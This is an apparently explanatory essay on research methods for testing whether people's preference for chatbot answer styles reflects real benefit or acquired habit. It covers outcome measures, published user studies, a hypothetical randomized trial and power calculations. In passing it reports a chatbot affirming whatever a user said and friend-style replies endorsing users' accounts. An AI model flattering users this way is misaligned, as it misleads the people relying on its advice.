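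The mere exposure effect, by definition, involves no new information about a thing's merits, so a trial could test for it by withholding that information. An extra group would read bulleted answers that they would never act on, to questions they had never asked. They would see the style as often as the other raters but couldn't find out whether it helped them. If their liking for it grew just as much, repetition alone would be enough to explain the increase. If liking grew only among raters who used the answers, those raters had probably learned that the style was useful or come to associate it with getting help. Researchers would then need to measure whether the style had actually helped.

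## Measuring whether the response helped

Outcome measures record what happened to someone after she used a response, such as whether she solved a problem or later regretted a decision. Researchers need outcome measures to apply the benefit criterion for a genuine preference.

### A procedure for testing benefit

1. Name what the response is for. The rice answers should help someone freeze and reheat rice safely.
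2. Choose an outcome that researchers can observe without asking whether she liked the response. They might describe rice that has stood on the counter for four hours and ask what she would do with it.
3. Measure her taste for assistant style on one set of blinded pairs, and keep a separate set of questions for the outcome.
4. For each question in the second set, randomly give her the assistant-style version, the plain version or no answer at all.
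5. Fix the delay before measurement in advance, to suit the purpose of the response.
6. Compare success between the versions, then check whether people who prefer a style also do better with it.

Step 3 needs separate sets because both versions contain the same facts. A rater who has read both to choose between them has already learned those facts, so it hardly matters which one she then uses.

The no-answer condition in step 4 shows whether the responses helped at all. Suppose people decide correctly 35% of the time with no answer and 60% of the time with either version. Then both versions raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the style made no difference. If people also scored 60% with no answer, they probably knew enough already, and the task would be a poor test of either style.

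### Choosing an outcome

| Kind of outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy and time | Correct decisions about new batches of rice, and the seconds each one took | People may succeed without learning anything |
| Later retention | The same test a week later, without the answer | People may look things up in the meantime |
| Decisions acted on | Whether she freezes the rice, and how | Following advice shows influence, which can be harmful |
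| Delayed re-rating | Her rating of the answer after eating the rice | It is still an opinion, and luck can affect it |
| Wellbeing | Mood or loneliness some weeks after a personal conversation | Much else affects it, so small effects require large samples |

Which response helps most can depend on the outcome measured. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI assistance improved people's scores while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. The assisted and unassisted scores were negatively correlated (−0.31 among 97 people), so those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. They may have let the AI do more of the work, or weaker participants may have relied on it more. A researcher who measured only the assisted rounds would have concluded that the assistance was a success.

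The delay before measuring should therefore match the user's purpose. Someone who wants dinner tonight needs the answer to work once, while a student needs to remember the method in the exam. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared a general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tool that guides students in testing software but leaves them to write the tests. Participants rated the general-purpose AI as more helpful, although it gave them no statistically significant advantage in how many of the software's requirements their tests covered. They may have rated it higher because it was convenient for finishing the exercise. The study had only one session, so it couldn't show which tool taught them more.

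### Do people choose the response that helps them?

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared preference with benefit directly. In the study, 126 people answered 300 questions, half of them maths problems and half trivia that required several facts. For each question, a language model had written two step-by-step plans that guided the solver without giving away the answer. Most users first saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search tool and a limit of three minutes. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

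A plan can look helpful merely because skilled people happened to receive it. To correct for this, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when she uses that plan, and γ sets how sharply success depends on the difference between skill and difficulty. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, with skill and difficulty in place of two responses' scores. The model treats the time taken over correct answers in a similar way. The plan with the lower β counts as more helpful.

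The table shows how often various predictors identified the more helpful plan, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better when GPT-4o followed it | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

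With 150 questions in each subject, a figure within about eight points of 50% is compatible with guessing, so users' preferences did not reliably beat chance. However, each plan had only about seven attempts, and the "more helpful" label must sometimes be wrong, which pulls every figure toward 50%. Suppose the labels are right for 75% of pairs and users really prefer the better plan 60% of the time. The table would then show:

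0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

Users may therefore be somewhat better judges than the table suggests.

Balepur and colleagues also compared people who received the plan they had picked with people who received the one they had rejected. The software assigned plans at random, and this comparison doesn't depend on the labels. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed, which also counts against the idea that each person knew which plan suited them and only the majority vote was wrong.

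Users preferred plans with fewer steps in both maths and trivia. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated more of the question's words, though this overlap did not predict helpfulness. A few surface features like these explained about 12% of the variation in preference for maths and 14% for trivia, but none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia. Balepur and colleagues describe the preference for brevity as a shallow bias, but it was partly justified, because shorter plans did help in trivia.

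The team also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans failed for unforeseeable reasons, such as a search that led to an irrelevant page. In another case, users may have rejected an unfamiliar method. The question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Most users preferred a plan that worked with season totals and divided at the end, in line with common advice to add before dividing. Users given that plan answered correctly 30% of the time, while everyone given the other plan, which first calculated points per game, answered correctly. These figures come from a handful of people, and any habit involved came from school rather than from chatbots.

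When solvers failed with an unhelpful plan, they had usually carried out a correct step badly rather than followed an incorrect one. Checking that two versions of a response contain the same facts therefore doesn't establish that people can use them equally well.

The study has no proper condition without assistance. People who chose to write their own plans were slower and less accurate, but because they chose to, the difference may not be due to the lack of assistance. The results also concern plans for questions with a known answer, so they may not hold for ordinary chatbot replies.

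#### An earlier test with programmers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could with automatic code suggestions, a chat window or, as a control, no AI. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked. The models are long out of date, but the gap between how much programmers liked the assistance and how well they performed with it is still instructive.

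Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, and those with CodeLlama-34b, an open model from Meta, took 64 seconds less. The smaller CodeLlama-7b made people 10 seconds slower. But programmers accepted only 5% of the larger CodeLlama's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's and 15% of GPT-3.5's. They also rated the larger CodeLlama least helpful of the three, at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the smaller one.

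The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive. Only GPT-3.5's time savings were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. No model detectably changed the number of tasks people completed.

Programmers had understandable reasons to dislike the larger CodeLlama. In more than half of the comments on its code suggestions, they complained that the suggestions didn't account for the context. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. The delay didn't measurably hurt anyone's performance, but waiting is unpleasant, and it is reasonable to rate a model lower for it.

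Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, in line with the time savings. The suggestions people kept were evidently a better guide to benefit than the ones they first accepted. For a written answer, the equivalent might be how much of it a person leaves in the email she sends.

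Participants with AI help spent about 26% less time on data manipulation tasks than the no-assistance group, but about 11% more on algorithmic problems. Researchers who compared only the assistants would have missed this, and on algorithmic problems they could have picked a winner that was no better than having no assistant.

### Rating an answer again after acting on it

Many answers have no hidden test to check them against, but researchers can wait until the person has acted and then ask her to rate the answer again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tried this with a browser extension that asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations during two weeks of ordinary use. When a user later opened an email that was on the same topic as an old conversation and shared enough words with it, the extension showed her that conversation and asked for new ratings.

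The team obtained both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of them and rose in 8, for an average drop of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed, at least one of five independent tests would reach that level about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. Clarity ratings fell in 29 conversations and rose in none, but that change was not significant.

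The interviews show why delayed ratings can be worth collecting. One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, until one pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Judging the answer's style more carefully would not have revealed that at the time. Another participant raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

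But a lower rating after two days isn't necessarily a better one. The matching email was only a sign that the user might have acted. Someone who first gave an answer the top score can't raise it later. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her more alert to the chatbot's habit of affirming whatever she said, so the measurement had probably changed her judgement. The researchers add that they can't tell whether ratings changed because of better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight.

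A larger study could separate some of these by randomising the timing. Half of the participants would re-rate the answer just before acting on it and half just after, with the same delay since the first rating. A difference between the groups would come from acting on the answer, because both would have had the same reminder and time to reflect. The second rating still can't replace a measured outcome. A cook whose rice tastes bad because the freezer is faulty may blame sound instructions.

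### Personal advice and emotional support

People often ask chatbots for personal advice, presumably to improve their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested whether such advice helps in a study of 2,302 UK adults. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

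By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. Their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's right after the conversation, by 0.09 on a combined score, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up (−0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04). Using advice-following as the outcome would therefore have made the chatbot look much more helpful than the wellbeing scores did.

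Participants' own accounts could have misled the researchers. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for its effect on how they felt than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. The same was true in the control group, which received advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or some may report both because they think the researchers expect it.

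The comparison with hobbies shows that discussing a personal problem had no lasting advantage over a casual chat. The control group also received some advice, and the comparison doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. To test that, researchers need a group without a chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial with such a group, in which 486 college students either received an AI wellbeing app or had only their colleges' existing support. That comparison captures every effect of receiving an app, including the expectation that it will help, so a full design would have both kinds of control group.

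Wellbeing scores may also be too broad to show the effect of one useful conversation. Someone who gets good advice about a sore knee may have less pain and still score the same on questions about mood, anxiety and job stress. A narrower outcome, such as whether the knee still hurts, would be a fairer test of that advice.

#### Replies that raters score alike

Raters may miss differences between emotional support responses that could matter later. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Other language models then scored how much each reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the poster's account of who was at fault and why.

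Friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than default replies. Compared with the default, friend replies endorsed the writer's account more and offered fewer new perspectives, while therapist replies endorsed it less and offered more. For instance, friend replies agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did.

The team then showed 94 American adults, whom it treated as lay raters, the three replies to one post without saying what had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. When two clinically trained judges agreed that a reply endorsed the writer's account in a particular way, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 60% of cases.

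That figure rests on only 30 cases, so the true rate is plausibly between 42% and 75%. The trained judges agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). Friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation on average, which could partly explain the similar ratings. The raters were also reading replies to other people's troubles rather than their own.

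Chi and colleagues say that they measured the replies, not how they affected the people who received them. Endorsement might prolong a person's anger, or it might be what someone needs after being treated unfairly. Their study shows that responses with equal ratings can still differ, but not which response helps more. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people in real disputes to receive one kind of reply and ask them a week later whether the dispute had grown worse.

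### When a gap between rating and outcome points to habit

Suppose raters strongly prefer bulleted instructions but make just as many mistakes with them as with plain ones. A rater who has never used a chatbot could show the same gap, so the gap alone isn't enough to call the preference a habit. She may have misjudged the instructions, since it is hard to predict how well they will work without trying them, as the plan study found. The response may have misled her, as an assertive tone led crowdworkers to overlook factual errors. Or she may value something the outcome doesn't measure, such as a shorter wait or a more pleasant experience.

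Habit is a possible explanation for the gap between preference and benefit only if that gap grows with exposure. To check this, researchers can compare newcomers with heavy users on how often they choose assistant style and how much it helps them, measured as their success rate with the assistant-style version minus their success rate with the plain one.

| Choose assistant style: newcomers, heavy users | Benefit of assistant style: newcomers, heavy users | Likely reading |
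|---|---|---|
| 62%, 62% | 0 points, 0 points | A shared liking or a shared mistake, unrelated to exposure |
| 52%, 62% | 0 points, 0 points | Taste grew without benefit, as habit would predict |
| 52%, 62% | 0 points, 6 points | The style has become useful to people who know it |
| 52%, 52% | 0 points, 6 points | Heavy users gained a skill without coming to like the style more |

Even the pattern in the second row doesn't prove habit. Heavy users may have come to trust the style more, or to find it less tiring to read. Measuring effort and confidence alongside success would help test these explanations. Selection could also produce this pattern unless researchers assign exposure at random.

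Existing studies make only parts of this comparison. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved puzzles with AI help that came either on request or automatically when they paused. Their previous experience with AI had no significant effect on any of their ratings of the help. This result gives no sign that a taste for AI assistance grows with experience, but it is not evidence about response style. Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, though the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Experienced users could be more likely to follow advice because they trust it out of habit, or because they are better at getting advice worth following.

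### A convention that has become useful

Suppose, as in the third row of the table, that researchers give people practical tasks, each with either a plain answer or an assistant-style one, and count how many tasks the people solve.

| | Plain version | Assistant-style version | Benefit of assistant style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-naive readers | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Heavy users | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

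The difference between the groups in how much the style helps is:

(66% − 60%) − (60% − 60%) = 6 percentage points

Both groups do equally well with the plain version, so heavy users aren't simply better at the tasks. They seem to have learned the conventions of this kind of answer. A naive reader gives every line the same attention, but heavy users may know that the bold labels mark the steps, that the opening compliment contains nothing they need, and that a warning usually comes near the end.

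Many conventions help people because they are used to them. A map with north at the top is no more accurate than one with south at the top, but people who have always used the first kind find their way faster with it. Their preference comes from exposure and is also well founded. The same is true of heavy users' preference for assistant style in this example. If a study treated habit and benefit as opposites, its results would have to leave out one of them.

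The result wouldn't show that assistant style is the best possible convention. If chatbots had always answered in short plain paragraphs, heavy users might have learned to read those just as efficiently. Researchers could train newcomers on one style or the other for several weeks, then test each group with the style it had practised. If both groups reached 66%, the benefit would come from practice with a consistent form rather than from bullet points themselves.

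Developers would still have to choose a default style. In the example, assistant style is a reasonable default because it helps heavy users and doesn't hurt naive readers. If naive readers had solved 66% of tasks with the plain version and 60% with the assistant-style one, the same default would help heavy users but hurt naive readers. The average over both groups might then show no effect, which is a good reason to report outcomes separately by exposure.

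With 1,000 independent attempts in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about six points, just enough to distinguish a six-point difference of this kind from zero. Measuring the time taken may also help, since practised readers could gain speed before they gain accuracy.

### Where outcomes run out

For some responses, no outcome can replace the reader's judgement. Testing whether people remember a poem or understood its imagery wouldn't show whether it helped, because a forgettable limerick may have been just what someone wanted for a birthday card. As with fiction, experienced judges are a better guide than such tests.

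Tone is sometimes easier to assess because it often affects someone other than the user. If a chatbot drafts a condolence letter, how the bereaved friend receives it matters more than whether the sender likes the draft. Researchers can ask the friend, who need not know that a chatbot was involved. They can't do this when the reply is meant only for the user.

Whether a response helped is even harder to measure when the user wants companionship. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, warmth made people want more AI company without detectably improving their emotional health. This doesn't necessarily mean the warm chatbots failed, since people may value a pleasant conversation for its own sake, as they value an evening with a friend that leaves them no healthier. Whether an outcome study should count that enjoyment is a value judgment that can't be settled by collecting more data.

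Sometimes researchers can measure an effect clearly and still disagree about whether it is good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether that helped them depends on whether their plans were sound. One remedy is to ask participants beforehand what they want from the conversation, because new doubts count differently for a student who wants to test her plan than for one who wants help carrying it out.

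A poor proxy can mislead as badly as a rating. Suppose a homework assistant comes in two versions, and a week after using one of them students take a test without help:

| | Problems solved with the assistant | Problems solved alone a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full solutions | 90% | 50% |
| Gives hints | 70% | 65% |

A developer who measured only homework scores would choose the version that gives full solutions. Students rating the two versions that evening would probably make the same choice, so the scores would seem to confirm the ratings even though both were wrong in the same way. Training on homework scores would then push the assistant further toward doing the students' work for them.

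Relying only on outcomes can also be paternalistic. Balepur and colleagues warn that training purely for helpfulness could produce the equivalent of telling people to eat their vegetables, and suggest presenting the useful response in a way people like. When two versions lead to the same success rate, there is no reason to withhold the one a rater prefers, even if she prefers it only out of habit.

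## Combining the designs in one study and reading mixed results

An outcome task shows whether a style helps people, and random assignment of exposure shows whether chatbots made them like it. A team that wants to know both has to combine the designs.

The study below and its results are hypothetical. It tests whether people like headings and bullet points in answers to everyday advice questions because they have used chatbots.

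### The plan

| Part of the study | Decision |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Benefit decides whether the preference counts as genuine; the team reports persistence separately |
| Raters | Adults who use chatbots less than once a week, with their past use on record |
| Blinded pairs | 120 practical questions, each with one answer in two versions: headings and bullet points, or plain paragraphs |
| Exposure | Random assignment to six weeks with an assistant that answers in headings and bullets, six weeks with one that answers in plain paragraphs, or no assistant |
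| Tests | 20 new pairs before the six weeks, 20 two days after they end, and 20 after the washout |
| Questions to raters | Which version they would rather have received, and whether each would have been good enough |
| Washout | A random half of each assistant group stops using chatbots for eight weeks |
| Outcome task | Twelve practical problems at the second test: five with a bulleted answer, five with a plain one and two with no answer |
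| Exclusions | Anyone who fails an attention check or leaves the first test unfinished, before assignment only |
| Main analysis | Choices at the second test, comparing everyone assigned to the bulleted assistant with everyone assigned to the plain one |

Neither version of an answer contains bold text, because raters might respond to the bolding instead of the layout. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from the French site compar:IA. In the 2,618 votes on requests for advice, each standard deviation of extra bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by about 39%, while headings and lists made no detectable difference. This result is only suggestive, because the team sorted the requests with a keyword rule it had not validated and the competing answers differed in content. But if the bulleted versions also had bold labels, nobody could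 tell which feature raters had come to like.

The two-day gap before the second test guards against a passing effect of the last conversation. Shi and colleagues had the same concern about their five-minute experiments, which was one reason they later ran a month-long study.

Question wording must also stay the same from test to test. Ibrahim and colleagues had to leave one baseline question out of an analysis because it asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly questions asked about the participant's own assigned chatbot.

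The team can borrow an attention check from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which compared how people judge the same responses in text and in speech. The study included one pair with a coherent response and a nonsensical one, and excluded anyone who preferred the nonsense. Five of 53 participants in the text group failed, as did seven of 53 in the audio group. Each participant judged 20 pairs. A text pair took 79 seconds on average, so 20 take about 26 minutes. Participants saw the two responses one after the other and scored the second slightly higher, which is a reason to randomise the order as well as the side of the screen.

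To avoid selection bias, the team excludes nobody after assignment, not even people who hardly used their assistant or who guessed the study's purpose.

### The model and its interaction term

The analysis predicts whether a rater picks the answer on the left:

log-odds of choosing left = a + b_style × S + b_exposure × E + b_both × (S × E) + S × (rater term + question term)

S is 1 if the bulleted answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. E is 1 for raters who had the bulleted assistant and 0 for those who had the plain one.

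- **a** is any general tendency to pick the left side.
- **b_exposure** is the difference between the groups in that tendency. It should be close to zero and has nothing to do with taste.
- **b_style** is the liking for the bulleted version among raters who had the plain assistant.
- **b_both** is the interaction between style and exposure, meaning how much stronger that liking is among raters who had the bulleted assistant. This coefficient answers the study's question.

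Suppose the plain-assistant group chooses the bulleted version in 52% of pairs and the bulleted-assistant group in 62%. Leaving aside the rater and question terms, b_style is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. The log-odds for the bulleted-assistant group are ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, so b_both is 0.49 − 0.08, or 0.41. Six weeks with the bulleted assistant instead of the plain one multiplied the odds of choosing the bulleted version by about 1.5.

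The value of b_style depends on how the team codes E. If the groups are coded −½ and ½ instead of 0 and 1, b_style becomes the average liking across both groups, about 0.28, while b_both stays at 0.41. A reader who compares b_style across two papers needs to know which coding each used.

The rater term allows for some people liking lists more than others in their group, and the question term allows for lists suiting some questions better than others. Statisticians call these random effects because they treat the raters and questions in the study as samples from larger populations. The model also needs a question term multiplied by E, in case exposure changes choices more for recipes than for job interviews. To reduce noise, the team adds each rater's choices at the first test as a predictor.

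Researchers often treat raters as a sample but forget to do the same with questions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that questions need the same treatment even if nobody drew them at random, because the researcher could have picked others and wants the conclusion to hold for those too. Without terms for questions in the model, the analysis supports a conclusion only about the 120 questions in the study.

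### How many raters the study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To detect 62% against 52% with 80% power, testing at the 5% level, each group needs this many independent choices:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.10² ≈ 380

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. But 20 choices by one rater aren't independent, since someone who likes lists tends to pick them every time. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methods guide, gives the standard correction for outcomes that come in clusters, such as students in one classroom. Here each rater is a cluster of m choices, and ICC is the correlation between two choices by the same rater:

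design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

Each group therefore needs 380 × 2.9, or about 1,100 choices, which takes 56 raters.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. It means that raters' underlying rates of choosing the bulleted version have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only ten points, the correlation would be about 0.04 and 34 raters would be enough. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a pilot. Published figures can mislead because rating studies often report a different quantity under the same name. For example, Broukhim and colleagues report an ICC of 0.24 for text, but it measures how much different raters agree about the same response. Using it in the formula by mistake would give a design effect of 5.6.

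Leaving out the correction altogether is worse. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations based on real ratings of toxic comments to find how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. When they ignored that the same people had rated many comments, 500 ratings seemed enough, but some measures needed 2,500 when they kept each group of raters together with the batch of comments it had judged.

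#### Planning for a smaller gap

An average effect of ten points may be too optimistic. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends considering how an effect might vary between people before settling on an average. For a ten-point average, half of the raters might have to shift by 20 points while the rest didn't change. If only a quarter shifted that much, the average would be five.

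Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. Detecting a difference between 57% and 52% takes about 1,550 independent choices per group. The correction raises that to 4,500, which requires 225 raters per group judging 20 pairs each. Asking each rater to judge 40 pairs instead would reduce the number of raters only to about 190.

The well-known rule that an interaction needs 16 times the sample of a main effect assumes that the interaction is half as large (Andrew Gelman, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2018). An interaction is a difference between two differences, so at the same sample size its standard error is twice the main effect's. The ratio of the effect to its standard error is therefore a quarter as large, and making up for that takes 4² = 16 times the sample. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, it needs only four times the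 sample.

The calculation above doesn't need multiplying by 16, because the gap between 62% and 52% is already the interaction. Each choice compares two styles, and the gap compares those choices between groups. The factor of 16 matters if a team planned its study around the overall style effect and looked at exposure afterwards. The team needs about 400 independent choices in total to show that raters choose the bulleted version 57% of the time instead of 50%. It needs about 6,400 to detect a gap between groups half as large as that seven-point effect. With only 400, it would have a 10% chance of detecting the gap, and by Gelman's calculation the statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true value.

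#### Enough questions as well as enough raters

Suppose the gap averages five points but varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of ten points. With only 20 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the estimate a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 points. More raters can't reduce this error, so even with unlimited raters the study would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the gap. With 120 questions, this part of the error falls to 0.9 points, and about 305 raters per group restore the power to 80%.

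| What the calculation includes | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| A gap of 62% against 52%, with 20 pairs per rater | 56 |
| A gap of 57% against 52% | 225 |
| The same gap, with the 120 questions treated as a sample | 305 |
| Dropout of 15% after assignment | 360 |
| Failure of the attention check by 10% before assignment | 400 |

With three groups, the team recruits 1,200 people. Using the first test as a predictor could reduce this number considerably, and by nearly half if raters' tastes would otherwise stay fixed, but the team can't count on that before a pilot.

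The washout has less power because it splits each assistant group in two. With about 150 raters in each half, the study can reliably detect a difference between raters who stopped using the assistant and those who continued only if it is at least six or seven points. A habituated taste worth five points could disappear completely during the washout, and the study might not detect the change.

These formulas are approximations. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends checking power by simulation when samples are small or when a yes-or-no outcome is very rare or very common. To do this, the team simulates data from its model a few thousand times, analyses each dataset as it plans to analyse the real one, and counts how often it detects the gap. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) used this method to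 plan a study with a similar model, estimating power separately for main effects and interactions.

### What each pattern of results allows the team to conclude

In the table, percentages are how often each group chooses the bulleted version at the second test, with the bulleted-assistant group first.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Rival explanation that survives | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
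| 62% and 61%; both groups solve more problems with bulleted answers | People like the style and it helps them; six weeks of exposure hardly changed their taste | Lists they had read before the study, from chatbots or elsewhere, formed the taste | Pay heavy users to stop, and see whether their preference falls |
| 62% and 52%; neither group solves more problems with bulleted answers | The assistant changed what people like without making the style more useful for these problems | The style saves effort, or people associate it with getting help | Measure effort, and add a group that reads bulleted answers but never acts on them |
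| 62% and 52%; only the bulleted-assistant group solves more problems with bulleted answers | People acquired the taste, and the style now helps those who have it | Practice with any consistent layout would have helped as much | Test each group on the layout it practised |
| 47% and 53% | Exposure made people like the style less | People learned to recognise chatbot answers and now distrust the source | Tell a random half of raters the true source; check whether the liking returns after the washout |
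| 54% and 52%, with an interval from −6 to +10 points | None: the data are compatible with a large rise and with a fall | The effect is small, or growing liking and growing irritation cancelled out | Use more raters and questions, and at least three levels of exposure |

The second row comes closest to habituated taste, but it depends on showing that the style brought no benefit, which is harder than failing to find one. With 305 raters per group and five attempts per version, the margin of error around the difference in benefit is about five points at best. The team should name the smallest benefit that would matter, say six points, before it sees any data. It can then claim there was no worthwhile benefit only if the whole interval lies below six points.

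Real results will often fall between the rows. Suppose the bulleted-assistant group chooses the bulleted version in 58% of pairs and the plain-assistant group in 52%, a gap of 6 points with an interval from 2.5 to 9.5. The style's benefit is one point larger in the bulleted-assistant group, with an interval from −4 to 6. After the washout, raters who gave up the bulleted assistant choose the bulleted version 3 points less often than those who kept it, with an interval from 8 points less to 2 points more.

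The only clear finding is the first, that having the bulleted assistant instead of the plain one made people choose bulleted answers more often. The team can't rule out that the style now helps people more than before, because the interval reaches the six-point threshold. It also can't say whether the taste lasts. Calling the preference either "just habit" or real would therefore rest on two uncertain results. The raters who had no assistant would show how much of the gap came from people getting used to plain prose.

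### A cheaper version with two designs

A team that can run only two designs should use blinded pairs and the outcome task, both in one session. About 150 raters each choose one answer from each of 20 pairs, then solve ten problems based on other questions, five with a bulleted answer and five with a plain one. The margin of error is about three points for the style effect and five for the benefit measured by the outcome task.

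This version omits random exposure, so it can't show that chatbots created the taste, but it can still lead to a useful conclusion. If people prefer the bulleted version and solve more problems with it, the preference is genuine by the benefit criterion, whether it came from chatbots, cookery books or school. A cheap exposure trial without an outcome task could show that people acquired the taste, but the team still wouldn't know whether to trust the ratings.

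The opposite choice makes sense if a team only wants to know whether chatbots change what people like. The team should keep the blinded pairs, drop the outcome task, and pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop using chatbots for several weeks.

A comparison between heavy users and newcomers is likely to be imprecise as well as open to selection bias, though either team will be tempted to add one because it takes only a few survey questions. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that the precision of an interaction estimate depends largely on the size of the smallest subgroup. A study with 400 heavy users and 40 newcomers estimates the gap between them about as precisely as one with 73 of each, so most of the heavy users add almost no precision.

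### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to a claim that raters' taste is "just habit" and equally to a claim that it is "real".

1. **Did the researchers say beforehand what would count as genuine?** If they didn't, ask whether the same figures would support the opposite conclusion under another criterion.
2. **Did the two versions have the same content?** Someone other than the raters should have checked. If the answers came from different models, a preference for the style may be a preference for better advice.
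3. **Did the researchers test the difference between groups directly?** A style effect that is significant among heavy users and not among newcomers doesn't show that the groups differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why studies too small to test an interaction can still seem to succeed. Showing that 62% differs from an even split takes about 130 independent choices. Showing that it differs from another group's 50% takes about 265 in each group, in line with the rule in *The ‘No-Way’ Interactions* that an effect present in one condition and absent in another needs at least twice as many people per condition.
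4. **What determined who had more exposure?** Unless it was chance, or something close to it, earlier taste may explain the gap.
5. **How did the researchers measure exposure?** A single question about frequency isn't enough.
6. **Could raters tell which answers came from a chatbot?** If heavy users could and newcomers couldn't, the groups may differ in their opinion of chatbots and not in taste.
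7. **How many raters and questions were there?** The number of choices can make a small study look large.
8. **Did anyone measure whether the preferred version helped, and for whom?** A claim that the taste is "just habit" needs evidence of no worthwhile benefit to heavy users, in addition to evidence that exposure caused the taste.
9. **Does a finding of "no effect" come with a narrow interval?** If the interval includes effects large enough to matter, the study hasn't ruled them out.
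10. **Has anyone repeated the result with new questions?** *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs fresh items as well as fresh participants, and often more items than the original had.

The French votes show why a large sample isn't enough. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. With 137,113 votes, the association is beyond doubt, but it doesn't prove that the public prefers chatbot formatting out of habit. The competing answers had different content, and the estimate fell to 11% in a model that also included length and language features such as variety of vocabulary. The data contain no record of anyone's chatbot use, no outcomes and no way to tell which votes came from the same person. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore don't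 claim that the association reflects either bias or quality, and they call for an experiment that randomly varies presentation while keeping content fixed.

### Whether to discount an acquired taste

Suppose the hypothetical study finds the larger gap, with raters at 62% after using the bulleted assistant, 52% after using the plain one and 54% with no assistant. Using the bulleted assistant then accounts for 8 points of the 62%. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether those 8 points should count when a developer trains a model or a website ranks models.

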